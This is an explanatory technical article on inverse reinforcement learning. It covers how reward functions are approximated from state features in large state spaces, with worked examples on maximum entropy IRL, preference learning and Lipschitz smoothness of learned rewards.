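# How reward functions are approximated from state features in large state spaces

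## Why can the reward not be observed for every state?

A reward function gives every situation an agent can be in a number for how desirable that situation is. It is central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. People can write these numbers down one by one for a small problem but not for a large one, so researchers instead learn the reward from human behaviour or judgements, as a function of measured properties of the situation. They first framed the problem this way in inverse reinforcement learning, where the task is to infer a person's goals from their actions. The reward models that developers now use to train language models follow the same pattern.

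### States, rewards and policies

The problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a reward function. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) uses a small MDP called Objectworld in its experiments. Objectworld is a square grid with coloured objects scattered over it.

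A state is a complete description of the agent's situation, which in Objectworld is the cell where it stands. The agent has five actions: it can move one step in any of four directions or stay put. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. In Objectworld, each action has a 30% chance of moving the agent in a different, random direction. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 now. The reward r(s) is the number attached to state s. Many authors let it depend on the action too, and write r(s, a), but the argument below is the same with state–action pairs in place of states.

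A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

Reward and value are easy to confuse. An empty cell next to a very good one has a low reward but a high value, because the good cell is one step away. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value, and a computer can search for that policy when the reward is known.

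Some problems come with a reward, such as chess, where a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0 (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Nobody has a comparable formula for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. In such cases, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) gives the learner the MDP without its reward, together with demonstrations, which are recorded paths of states and actions from someone who does the task well. The learner then looks for the reward function that best explains the demonstrations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the problem in much the same way. According to the forum LessWrong, Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000) derived three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Rawat and Rust trace a related problem in control theory to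 Rudolf Kálmán's work of 1964.

The learner also needs a feature vector f(s), a list of numbers that describes state s. In Objectworld with red and blue objects, f(s) can hold the distance from cell s to the nearest red object and the distance to the nearest blue one. For a road segment, it might hold the expected travel time, length, speed limit and surface. Features usually discard information. For example, Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, suggests storing a car's average speed instead of its position at every moment.

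### What stands in the way of a table

The simplest way to represent an unknown reward is with a table that holds one independent number for each state, called a tabular reward. One of Ng and Russell's algorithms uses this representation. For a 32-by-32 grid, the table has 1,024 entries, which a computer can easily handle.

The table grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Rawat and Rust restate the general rule that if d variables describe the state and each can take N values, there are about Nᵈ states. The grid has N = 32 and d = 2, so adding the agent's speed at 32 levels raises the count to 32,768. With six such variables, it exceeds a billion. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) uses a worldwide road network with about 200 million states, each of them a road segment. A person who scored one state per second without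 stopping would finish the grid in 17 minutes and the road network in a little over six years. If a variable is continuous, as positions and speeds are in robotics, no finite table can list every state unless the variable is first divided into steps.

Even if the state space were small enough to score every state by hand, the scorer would still have to know each state's reward. No instrument can measure the reward of a road segment directly. How good a route is depends on a blend of traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and Barnes and colleagues point out that travellers' preferences among these factors show only in what they physically do.

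Asking people to write down their preferences does not work well either. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, attribute part of the difficulty of designing rewards to the user, who has "only an implicit understanding of the task objective". In an example from Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a car has to merge onto a crowded freeway. The designer gives +1 to any action near the junction that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic, and −1 to any action that does the opposite. This reward leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to add terms and then tune them against one another. Alexander raises the same problem with weights, since somebody would have to decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign.

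Actions and judgements do carry information about the reward, but for whole stretches of behaviour rather than single states. A driver who takes the longer of two routes shows, roughly, that its total reward is higher, but not which segment made the difference. It could be one bad junction on the short route or a slightly better surface all along the long one. Direct judgements can be just as coarse. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared pairs of short segments of an agent's behaviour, and those comparisons covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. That was enough to train the agent, but it would have left a table of rewards for every state almost entirely blank.

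Demonstrations also leave most of the reward table blank. In the Objectworld experiments of Levine and colleagues, each example path was eight steps long, and the learner received between 4 and 128 of them. Sixteen paths cover at most 128 of the 1,024 cells, or one in eight, and give little evidence about the rest. If the demonstrator could easily have entered a cell but chose not to, that is some evidence about its reward, but there is hardly any for cells far from every path.

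The visited states are also unrepresentative. People who do a task well spend their time in good states, so a careful driver's record contains no examples of driving along the pavement, even though the reward there would be useful for learning. Arora and Doshi count extrapolation to undemonstrated states among the primary challenges of the field. They add that larger problems require the expert to demonstrate more paths for the same coverage. Faster computers help with a large table, but they can't supply a preference that exists only in someone's head or the reward for a state that nobody visited.

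### A reward over features

The way out is to stop treating states as unrelated to one another. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formulation. Where the reward cannot be observed for every state, they do not model it state by state; they impose the condition that states with similar features should have similar rewards. In symbols:

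r(s) = g(f(s)).

The calculation has two steps. The feature map f turns the state into N numbers, and the function g turns those N numbers into a single reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues write the second step as g(f, θ), where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of g. The family of functions from which the learner picks g is the function approximator. Learning the reward now means finding θ, and the size of θ need not grow with the number of states. If g is a weighted sum of the two distances in Objectworld, the learner has two weights to find in place of 1,024 table entries. Every demonstrated step, wherever on the grid it happened, bears on the same two weights. (How to fit them when no reward ever appears in the data is a problem of its own.)

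Under the formula, cells with identical feature vectors must have identical rewards, whatever g is. For example, two cells in opposite corners of the grid have the same feature vector, and so the same reward, if each is 2 steps from a red object and 5 steps from a blue one. Cells whose features are merely close will have close rewards if g changes gradually, but may not if it changes abruptly. Whether similar states get similar rewards therefore depends on the choice of g, which Wulfmeier and colleagues warn has "a dramatic impact" on which preferences the learner can capture.

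A table is a special case of the same formula, in which f(s) is a list of 1,024 entries with a 1 in the position of the current cell and zeros everywhere else, and g is a weighted sum. Each cell then has its own weight, so evidence about one cell's reward does not change the estimate for any other. A tabular reward therefore differs from a feature-based one in its features, which do not allow states to resemble one another.

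Before the 2015 notation, Ng and Russell had already used tables for finite state spaces and a linear function of features for spaces that might be infinite. How much data features save depends on what the learner is trying to find out. The apprenticeship methods that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004 aim only to behave as well as the expert. Arora and Doshi report that the number of demonstrations these methods need depends on the number of features, not the size of the state space.

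In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) considered a learner that wants to find all the rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour, of which there are usually many. They proved that the number of samples of expert behaviour it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if the expert never randomises, the learner can ask what the expert would do in any state, and rewards and transitions are both linear in known features. The dependence on the number of states disappears if the learner already knows the expert's policy, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in finding out what the expert would do in each state. Lazzati and colleagues avoided this difficulty by instead measuring how compatible a given reward is with the demonstrations. Their algorithm for doing so needs an amount of data that does not depend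 on the number of states, at least in the linear case.

The choice of features also limits which rewards can be represented. If scenery matters to travellers but f(s) has no entry for scenery or anything correlated with it, no g can assign a higher reward to a road for its scenery. Arora and Doshi therefore treat the choice of features as prior knowledge that someone has to get right, which they note is often difficult in practice.

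### Carrying a reward to a new environment

The second benefit of the formula is that the learned reward can be reused when the environment changes. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", usually in comparison with a policy. A small change in the environment, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, can make a learned policy useless while the reward stays as valid as before.

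That argument covers a change in the transitions. A table of rewards still works well enough after such a change because the states are the same, but it fails when the states themselves change. The learner cannot use the entry for row 5, column 9 of one grid to predict the reward at the same position in another grid where the objects stand elsewhere. Levine and colleagues make this point about rewards fitted directly to each state, which they say "would not be portable to novel state spaces". With r(s) = g(f(s)), the learner measures the features of the new cells and applies the old g. This works only if the new environment has the same features and the true reward depends on them by the same rule.

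Experimenters test this in transfer environments built to meet both conditions. Levine and colleagues learned a reward on one random Objectworld, then tested it on four more with the same grid size and number of colours but with the objects in new positions. They repeated each test eight times. Wulfmeier and colleagues followed the same scheme.

Both groups score the result by the expected value difference, which is the true reward lost by trusting the learned one. The calculation starts by finding the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. The experimenter then works out how much discounted reward this policy collects under the true reward function, and subtracts that from what the truly optimal policy collects:

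expected value difference = V(best policy for the true reward) − V(best policy for the learned reward),

with both values computed under the true reward. Zero means that nothing was lost.

Arora and Doshi explain why comparing two reward functions number by number, instead of comparing values, would mislead. Multiplying every reward by 30 makes each number wrong but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Conversely, two reward functions can agree nearly everywhere and still produce very different behaviour because of a few states. Counting the states where the two policies disagree is no better, since one wrong action at a decisive moment can ruin the task.

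A small example shows why a score on the training environment is not enough. Suppose the agent collects its reward once, where it stops, and the true reward is 10 beside a red object and 0 elsewhere. In the training grid, a red and a blue object are side by side, and the learner has wrongly concluded that the reward comes from being near the blue one. In the transfer grid, the two objects are far apart.

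- Training grid: the best policy earns 10 and the learned policy earns 10, so the difference is 0.
- Transfer grid: the best policy earns 10 and the learned policy earns 0, so the difference is 10.

Levine and colleagues expected this pattern from any method that expresses the reward through the wrong features, since it may do well where it was trained but should do badly elsewhere. The measure requires the true reward, so experimenters can use it only where they set that reward themselves. Nobody knows the true reward of real drivers, so Barnes and colleagues had to judge their road-network rewards by how well the highest-reward route matched the one the driver took.

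## How is a reward function fitted when no reward is ever seen?

Finding θ in r(s) = g(f(s), θ) resembles regression, except that in inverse reinforcement learning the rewards are never observed. In regression, a learner adjusts a function until its outputs match known values, as when a model of house prices learns from houses whose features and sale prices are both on record. Levine and colleagues point out that regression with a Gaussian process, one possible choice for g, needs input–output pairs, while their learner sees only the expert's actions.

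Without observed rewards, the learner relies on expert demonstrations and an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. The assumption lets it predict what the expert would do under any candidate reward. It then adjusts the reward parameters θ to reduce the mismatch between the prediction and the demonstrations.

### Requiring the expert to win

Ng and Russell's algorithms assume that the expert acts optimally. In every state, the expert's action must then be at least as good as any other. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the resulting condition from the definition of an optimal policy. The reward r(s) is the same whichever action the agent takes in s, so it cancels, and only the expected value of the next state matters:

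Σ T(s′ | s, expert's action) V(s′) ≥ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and action a.

When the expert's policy is fixed, V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The conditions are therefore linear inequalities, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can search for rewards that satisfy them.

A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the inequalities that require the expert's actions to be at least as good as the alternatives, so Ng and Russell pick the reward that makes the expert's actions better by the largest gap. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list two additions that make this workable. One is a cap on the reward, since doubling every reward would otherwise double the gap. The other is a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. In a continuous state space nobody can write down every inequality, so the learner samples some of them, uses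 a weighted sum of features as the reward, and penalizes each violated inequality.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich applied the idea to whole plans in 2006 with maximum margin planning. The expert's plan must receive more reward than every other plan, by a margin that grows with how much the other plan differs from it. In Oh's formulation, the learner looks for the smallest feature weights that achieve this, and a slack variable for each demonstration allows a shortfall in exchange for a penalty.

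Margin methods have trouble with inconsistent experts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argue in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that often no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else. If a driver takes one route on Monday and another on Tuesday between the same two places, neither route can beat the other by a margin. The driver may have made a mistake or responded to something the features leave out.

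### Making better paths more likely

Ziebart and colleagues replaced the requirement to win with a probability. In their maximum entropy model, the chance that the expert takes a path ζ is proportional to the exponential of its total reward R(ζ):

P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and one extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.72 times as likely. An imperfect path is merely less probable, so it no longer contradicts the model.

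The exponential follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the model must reproduce the average feature totals of the demonstrated paths. Many distributions over paths satisfy this constraint. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), because it adds no preference among paths beyond what the feature totals require. Maximising entropy under these constraints with Lagrange multipliers gives log P(ζ) = θᵀf(ζ) + constant, where f(ζ) is the feature total of path ζ. The multipliers θ are the reward weights.

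Listing all the paths is hopeless in a large problem because their number grows exponentially with their length. Soft value iteration gets the same probabilities by working backwards from the goal, one state at a time:

Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. Ordinary value iteration, the standard way to compute an optimal policy, sets V(s) to the largest Q. The log-sum-exp is a "soft" maximum. It is close to the largest Q when one action is much better than the rest, and further above it when several are about equally good.

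In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, a driver can go from A to B by three equally good routes. Routes 1 and 2 share a road out of A and split at a junction, while route 3 is separate throughout. Let all rewards be 0 and γ = 1.

- At the junction, V = log(1 + 1) = 0.69, because two routes lead on from there.
- At A, the shared road has Q = 0.69 and route 3 has Q = 0, so V = log(2 + 1) = 1.10.
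- The driver takes the shared road with probability exp(0.69 − 1.10) = 2/3 and route 3 with probability 1/3. Each route therefore has probability 1/3.

If the probabilities depended on the ordinary maximum instead, both roads out of A would have equal value, so Route 3 would get 50% and the other two routes 25% each, although all three have the same reward.

### From visit counts to parameters

The learner now looks for the reward under which the demonstrations are most probable. For a single demonstrated path, the log-likelihood is

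log P(ζ) = R(ζ) − log Z.

Raising r(s) by a small amount changes the first term in proportion to the number of times ζ visits s. It changes log Z in proportion to the number of visits the model expects, because differentiating log Z weights each path's visits by exp(R)/Z, which is that path's probability. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient is

∂L/∂r(s) = μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)],

the expert's average number of visits to s minus the model's expected number. This difference does the job of the error in ordinary regression. The learner raises the reward of a state that the expert visits more often than the model predicts, and lowers it where the expert visits less often.

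Suppose 60% of recorded trips from A to B follow route 3, and routes 1 and 2 get 20% each. The error is 0.60 − 0.33 = +0.27 on route 3, 0.20 − 0.33 = −0.13 on the separate parts of routes 1 and 2, and 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27 on the road they share. It is zero at A because every trip starts there. If each segment's reward could be adjusted independently, training would continue until route 3 was three times as likely as each of the other routes, which requires its total reward to be log 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than theirs.

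With a reward over features, the errors have to change θ. The chain rule multiplies each state's error by the effect of θ on that state's reward, then adds up the results:

∂L/∂θ = Σₛ (μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]) · ∂g(f(s), θ)/∂θ.

Suppose the only feature is kilometres of motorway, with 2 on route 3, 1 on the separate part of route 1 and none elsewhere, and the reward is θ times that number. The gradient is 0.27 × 2 − 0.13 × 1 ≈ 0.4, which is the difference between the average motorway distance in the demonstrated trips (1.4 km) and the model's prediction (1.0 km). With a step size of 0.1, θ rises from 0 to 0.04. This raises the reward of every segment with motorway, including any that nobody drove on.

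Training stops at θ ≈ 0.64, where the model's average reaches 1.4 km. The model then assigns probabilities of 55% to route 3, 29% to route 1 and 15% to route 2, while the true shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. Errors on individual segments remain, but they cancel when weighted by the feature, and a single weight cannot give a better fit.

Wulfmeier and colleagues used this separation to train a neural network. Their Algorithm 1 starts from initial network weights and repeats the following steps:

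1. Run the features of every state through the network to get a reward for each.
2. Run soft value iteration on these rewards until the values stop changing, which gives a policy.
3. Put all the probability on the start state and move it forward through the environment according to that policy. Adding up the probability in each state over time gives E[μ].
4. Subtract E[μ] from the expert's visit counts.
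5. Send the differences back through the network by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer, and update the weights.

The objective includes a penalty on large weights. Only the first and last steps depend on the form of g, so the same loop can train any differentiable function. Wulfmeier and colleagues note that the linear method of 2008 is the special case of a network with one linear output. The entropy justification does not carry over to nonlinear rewards, though. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the procedure is then just maximum likelihood, which still seems to work well in practice.

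Ziebart and colleagues tested the linear version on taxi journeys in Pittsburgh. They modelled the road network with over 300,000 road segments as states, and collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 drivers. The features sorted roads by type, speed and number of lanes, and junctions by the kind of turn. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route on average. Maximum margin planning reached 75.3%, and choosing the fastest route reached 72.4%. The gain over the margin method was statistically significant but modest. The maximum entropy model also gives the probability of any route, which the margin method cannot.

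### When actions have random outcomes

The formula P(ζ) ∝ exp(R(ζ)) is exact only if the outcome of each action is certain. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied it by the transition probabilities as an approximation. Gleave and Toyer show that this can make the modelled expert seek out risk, because a lucky path with a large reward gets a large weight even if the agent has little chance of completing it.

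For example, an expert might choose between a safe action with reward 0 and a gamble whose reward is 5 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise. The approximation gives the gamble a weight of 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 14.8, against 1 for the safe action, so it predicts that the expert gambles 94% of the time. Soft value iteration as written above averages the outcomes before taking the exponential, so it values the gamble at −4 and predicts that the expert takes it about 2% of the time.

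That version is called maximum causal entropy because each choice depends only on what the agent knows when it acts. Its gradient is again a difference between the expert's and the model's visits. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the principle to models of very large populations of interacting agents.

In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) derived the older maximum entropy model without the approximation. They defined it as the distribution over paths that is closest to the environment's randomness while matching the expert's features. They also found that the published algorithms computed the model's visit counts only approximately, which the original authors confirmed. An exact algorithm recovered rewards better in their experiments, so some errors once blamed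 on the model may have come from the approximate counts.

### Learning from comparisons

People can also supply judgements in place of demonstrations. A person sees two items, such as two short segments of behaviour, and says which is better. The Bradley–Terry formula turns their total rewards R₁ and R₂ into a probability:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the maximum entropy model with only two paths to choose from. The normalizing constant Z has just two terms, so the learner can compute it without planning.

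The learner again maximises the log-likelihood of the observed choices. If the person prefers item 1, the gradient is 1 − P for R₁ and −(1 − P) for R₂. If both rewards start at 0, P is 0.5, and an update with a step size of 0.1 changes the rewards to 0.05 and −0.05. P is then 0.525, so the next update for the same preference is slightly smaller, at 0.475 times the step size instead of 0.5. If people prefer item 1 in eight out of ten comparisons, the updates cancel on average when R₁ − R₂ reaches log 4 ≈ 1.39. When g computes the rewards, the chain rule gives the gradient for θ as before. Developers train the reward models for language models with the same formula, usually with two responses to one prompt as the items.

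Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, dispute the assumption that people choose between segments of behavior by comparing total rewards. In one of their examples, one segment ends with a speeding car about to hit a wall, while in the other a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total reward because the crash comes after it ends, yet most people would presumably prefer the second. They propose comparing regret, which is how far each segment falls short of the best possible decisions. Regret predicted people's choices better in their grid-world experiment, and the rewards learned with it tended to produce better policies. However, calculating regret requires the optimal values under the learned reward, which reintroduces the planning problem, so their practical algorithm approximates regret.

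### The cost of planning inside the loop

Learning from demonstrations with the loop above requires solving a planning problem at every update. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, timed a single update on Objectworld grids of different sizes. The linear maximum entropy method took 0.017 seconds with 25 states and almost six hours with 9,025. Some of that time must be due to the implementation, since Ziebart and colleagues had already handled a far larger road network, partly by considering only a limited set of reasonably good routes.

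Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, doubted that repeated planning could scale to complex physical systems. They cited Abbeel's work on aerobatic helicopters, in which the researchers tried apprenticeship learning, gave up on it, and recorded reference flights by human pilots instead.

One remedy is to estimate the model's visit counts from a sample of paths. The learner draws paths from a policy it can already run and weights each by exp(R) divided by its probability under that policy, so high-reward paths that the policy rarely produces count for more. Gleave and Toyer describe guided cost learning, a 2016 method that works this way and has scaled to simulated robots with continuous movements. Li and Burdick object that someone must first cut recordings of human motion into segments, and that the chosen length affects the result.

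Another remedy is to learn values first and calculate the reward from them. Li and Burdick fit one function, h(s) = r(s) + γV(s), to the demonstrated actions. With known transitions, averaging h over the possible next states gives Q for each action, the largest Q gives V(s), and subtraction gives the reward:

r(s) = h(s) − γV(s).

Any h yields a consistent set of rewards and values, so there is nothing to solve. With a neural network for h, an update on 9,025 states took 3.3 seconds. Dvijotham and Todorov had used a similar trick in a special class of MDPs where an explicit formula gives the reward from the values. On their grid worlds, the maximum entropy method gave the same result but took about 20 times as long.

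This faster method generalises less well because the features now describe h, which includes future rewards and therefore depends on the layout of the environment. An h learned on one grid cannot be relied on in another, even if the true reward follows the same rule in both. To fix this, Dvijotham and Todorov suggest learning the values first, then fitting the resulting rewards to features by ordinary linear regression.

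*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) breaks the whole task into standard supervised problems. Its method, GenPQR, needs one extra fact to settle which of many equivalent rewards to return. The simplest is an action a₀, such as doing nothing, whose reward is known to be 0 in every state. The method then has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, log π(a | s).
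2. Start with Q = 0. For each recorded step from s to s′, calculate the target log π(a | s) + γQ(s′, a₀), and fit a new Q to these targets by regression. Repeat until Q settles.
3. Return the reward r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀).

Here the regressions do have target values, which the learner computes from the expert's action probabilities. If the driver at A chose among the three routes in a single step, the classifier would learn probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With route 1 as a₀, route 3 gets a reward of log 0.6 − log 0.2 = 1.10, the same as before.

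Error in the estimated reward comes from both the classifier and the regressions. The classifier's contribution can be large when the expert almost never varies its actions, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is hard to estimate. In simulations, GenPQR did better than DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns part of its solution only from steps where the expert took a₀. With 200 recorded paths and a₀ rare, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 paths and a₀ more common, the gap narrowed to 0.60 against 0.70, so most of GenPQR's advantage in the first case came from using steps that DeepPQR had to leave out.

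## How does a function of features give similar states similar rewards?

The condition that Wulfmeier and colleagues impose, that states with similar features should have similar rewards, combines two assumptions.

The formula r(s) = g(f(s)) assigns the same reward to any two states with the same feature vector f(s). If the true rewards of those states differ, the features leave out something that the true reward depends on.

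Whether states with nearly identical features get nearly identical rewards depends on g, the function that maps features to rewards. For example, if g gives a reward of 1 when the first feature is at least 0.95 and 0 otherwise, states with values of 0.96 and 0.94 for that feature get rewards of 1 and 0. Some true reward functions also have jumps like this.

When features are continuous, sharing rewards only between identical states achieves almost nothing, because a new state hardly ever matches an old one exactly. Long, Li and Wu (2026), in *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels*, make the same point about navigation and robot control, where a learner leaves almost all state–action pairs unvisited. They therefore assume a limit on how fast the reward can change between neighbouring pairs.

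### A choice among three routes

Suppose a driver chooses among three routes, and the features are the shares of motorway and back road. Route A is all motorway, with features (1, 0). Route B is all back road, with features (0, 1). Route C is nine-tenths motorway, with features (0.9, 0.1). In four recorded trips, the driver takes A three times, B once and C never. If each route counts as a single state, the maximum entropy model gives each route a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the route's reward.

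All rewards start at 0, so the model gives each route probability 1/3. The errors, the expert's share of trips minus the model's, are +0.417 for A, −0.083 for B and −0.333 for C.

With a tabular reward, each route's error changes only that route's reward. None of the four trips took C, so its error is always −P(C). This is negative however small P(C) becomes, so training lowers C's reward without limit and ever further below A's. The probabilities of A and B approach 75% and 25%. A penalty on large rewards would stop the fall at a finite value that depends on the penalty's strength.

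A linear reward has two weights, and the errors reach them through the features:

- The motorway weight changes in proportion to 0.417 − 0.9 × 0.333 = +0.117.
- The back-road weight changes in proportion to −0.083 − 0.1 × 0.333 = −0.117.

After one update with a step size of 1, C's reward rises to 0.9 × 0.117 − 0.1 × 0.117 = 0.09, although the driver never took C. Training stops at weights of about 0.33 and −0.33, where the model's average motorway share matches the driver's 75%.

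| Route | Features | Driver's trips | Tabular reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 75% | 75% | 41% |
| B | (0, 1) | 25% | 25% | 21% |
| C | (0.9, 0.1) | 0% | 0% in the limit | 38% |

The linear reward generalises to routes that were not in the data. Suppose C had not existed when the driver made the four trips. A linear fit to A and B alone would make A three times as likely as B. When C opened, the same fit would predict shares of 45% for A, 15% for B and 40% for C, which is a reasonable guess because C is so much like A. A tabular reward would leave C at its initial value.

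However, the linear model cannot fit some data that the table can. C's reward always equals 0.9 times A's plus 0.1 times B's, so it lies between them, close to A's. To make C a hundred times less likely than A, the learner would need a gap of log 100 ≈ 4.6 between their rewards, and therefore a gap of 46 between A's and B's. B would then be about 10²⁰ times less likely than A, but the driver took B once in four trips. The linear model's best fit gives the four observed trips a joint probability of only 0.014, compared with 0.012 for choosing at random and 0.105 for the table.

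Four trips are too few to show which model is wrong. If C's true probability were 38%, a driver would avoid it four times in a row about 15% of the time. The probability of avoiding it forty times in a row is about five in a billion, yet after forty such trips the linear fit would still give C 38% if the ratio of A to B stayed the same. Adding a feature, such as a toll that only C charges, can fix this where more data cannot, because it lets the learner lower C's reward without changing A's.

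### How far apart can two rewards be?

The usual way to make smoothness precise is the Lipschitz bound. A function g is Lipschitz with constant L if, for all feature vectors x and x′,

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary distance between them. Asadi (2020), in *Smoothness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Action Spaces*, describes L as the steepest slope of any line that joins two points on the function's surface. At distance zero, the bound reduces to the assumption that identical features have identical rewards. If there are finitely many distinct feature vectors, every reward function satisfies the bound for some L, so it is only informative when L is small.

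For a linear reward, L is the length of the weight vector, ‖θ‖, because the difference between two rewards is θ · (x − x′), and an inner product is never larger than the product of the vectors' lengths. In the example, ‖θ‖ = 0.46 and A and C are 0.14 apart, so their rewards can differ by at most 0.065, and C must be at least exp(−0.065) = 94% as likely as A. The actual difference equals this maximum because the step from A to C points in the direction in which the reward changes fastest.

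A kernel method builds g by adding up kernel functions centred on particular feature vectors: g(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). The size of such a function is its norm ‖g‖, where ‖g‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The bound becomes

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ ‖g‖ √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

*Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Fiedler, 2023) proves the bound in one line. In the space of functions that the kernel generates, g(x) is the inner product of g with the function k(·, x). The difference g(x) − g(x′) is therefore the inner product of g with k(·, x) − k(·, x′), which cannot exceed the product of their lengths. The length of k(·, x) − k(·, x′) is the square root in the bound, and *High-Dimensional Function Approximation* (2017) writes it in this form. If k(x, x′) = x · x′, the square root equals ‖x − x′‖ and the bound is the same as the linear one.

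The square root works as a distance, but it depends on the kernel and may have little to do with the ordinary distance between features. For example, a kernel that equals 1 for identical vectors and 0 for all others puts every pair of different states √2 apart, however similar they are, so the reward function becomes a lookup table. The common Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²), has a length scale ℓ, which some methods learn from the data. With ℓ = 1, the kernel distance is 0.14 between A and C and 1.12 between A and B. With ℓ = 0.1, the distances are 1.12 and 1.41, so the bound allows C's reward to differ from A's by almost as much as B's can.

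For the Gaussian kernel, the kernel distance is never more than ‖x − x′‖/ℓ, so g is also Lipschitz in the ordinary sense, with constant ‖g‖/ℓ. But Fiedler shows that other kernels, even Lipschitz ones, can generate functions that are not Lipschitz. One such kernel is k(x, x′) = min(x, x′) for numbers between 0 and 1. Its kernel distance is √|x − x′|, so a step of 0.0001 in the feature gives a kernel distance of 0.01, and this distance puts no upper limit on the slope of g.

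A neural network applies simple functions in sequence, and Asadi proves that the Lipschitz constant L of such a sequence is at most the product of the functions' constants. Adding a constant vector has L = 1, as does the common activation function max(0, z). For multiplication by a weight matrix, L is at most the matrix's norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A network built from these functions with two weight matrices of norms 3 and 2 therefore has L ≤ 6. With ten matrices of norm 2, the upper bound is 1,024.

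The product can become too large to be informative. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) constrained the weights of a 145-million-parameter language model during training. The model had a competitive accuracy of 39.4% and an upper bound on L of 10²⁶⁴, but the values inside it stayed far below the worst case that bound allows. A huge bound therefore doesn't establish whether a network is smooth or rough. Some methods need a guarantee of smoothness, such as the one in *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025), whose theory holds only if the learned reward has L ≤ 1. The reward's constant follows from those of two networks and the function that compares their outputs.

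### What an update at one state does to another

The Lipschitz bound limits the rewards that a learner can end up with. To see how one state's data reach another state, follow a single update. If state s has error e(s), a step of size η changes θ by η e(s) ∇g(f(s)), where ∇g is the list of derivatives of the reward with respect to each parameter. To first order, the reward at another state s′ then changes by

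Δr(s′) ≈ η e(s) ∇g(f(s′)) · ∇g(f(s)).

The inner product of the two gradients decides how much of the change at s carries over to s′. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derive this for action values instead of rewards, but the algebra is the same. It puts the different kinds of g on one scale:

- **Table:** each state has its own parameter, so the inner product is 0 between different states and nothing carries over.
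- **Linear reward:** the gradient is the feature vector itself, so the inner product is f(s) · f(s′). It never changes, and the formula is exact.
- **Neural network:** the gradients depend on the current parameters, so the inner product changes as training proceeds.

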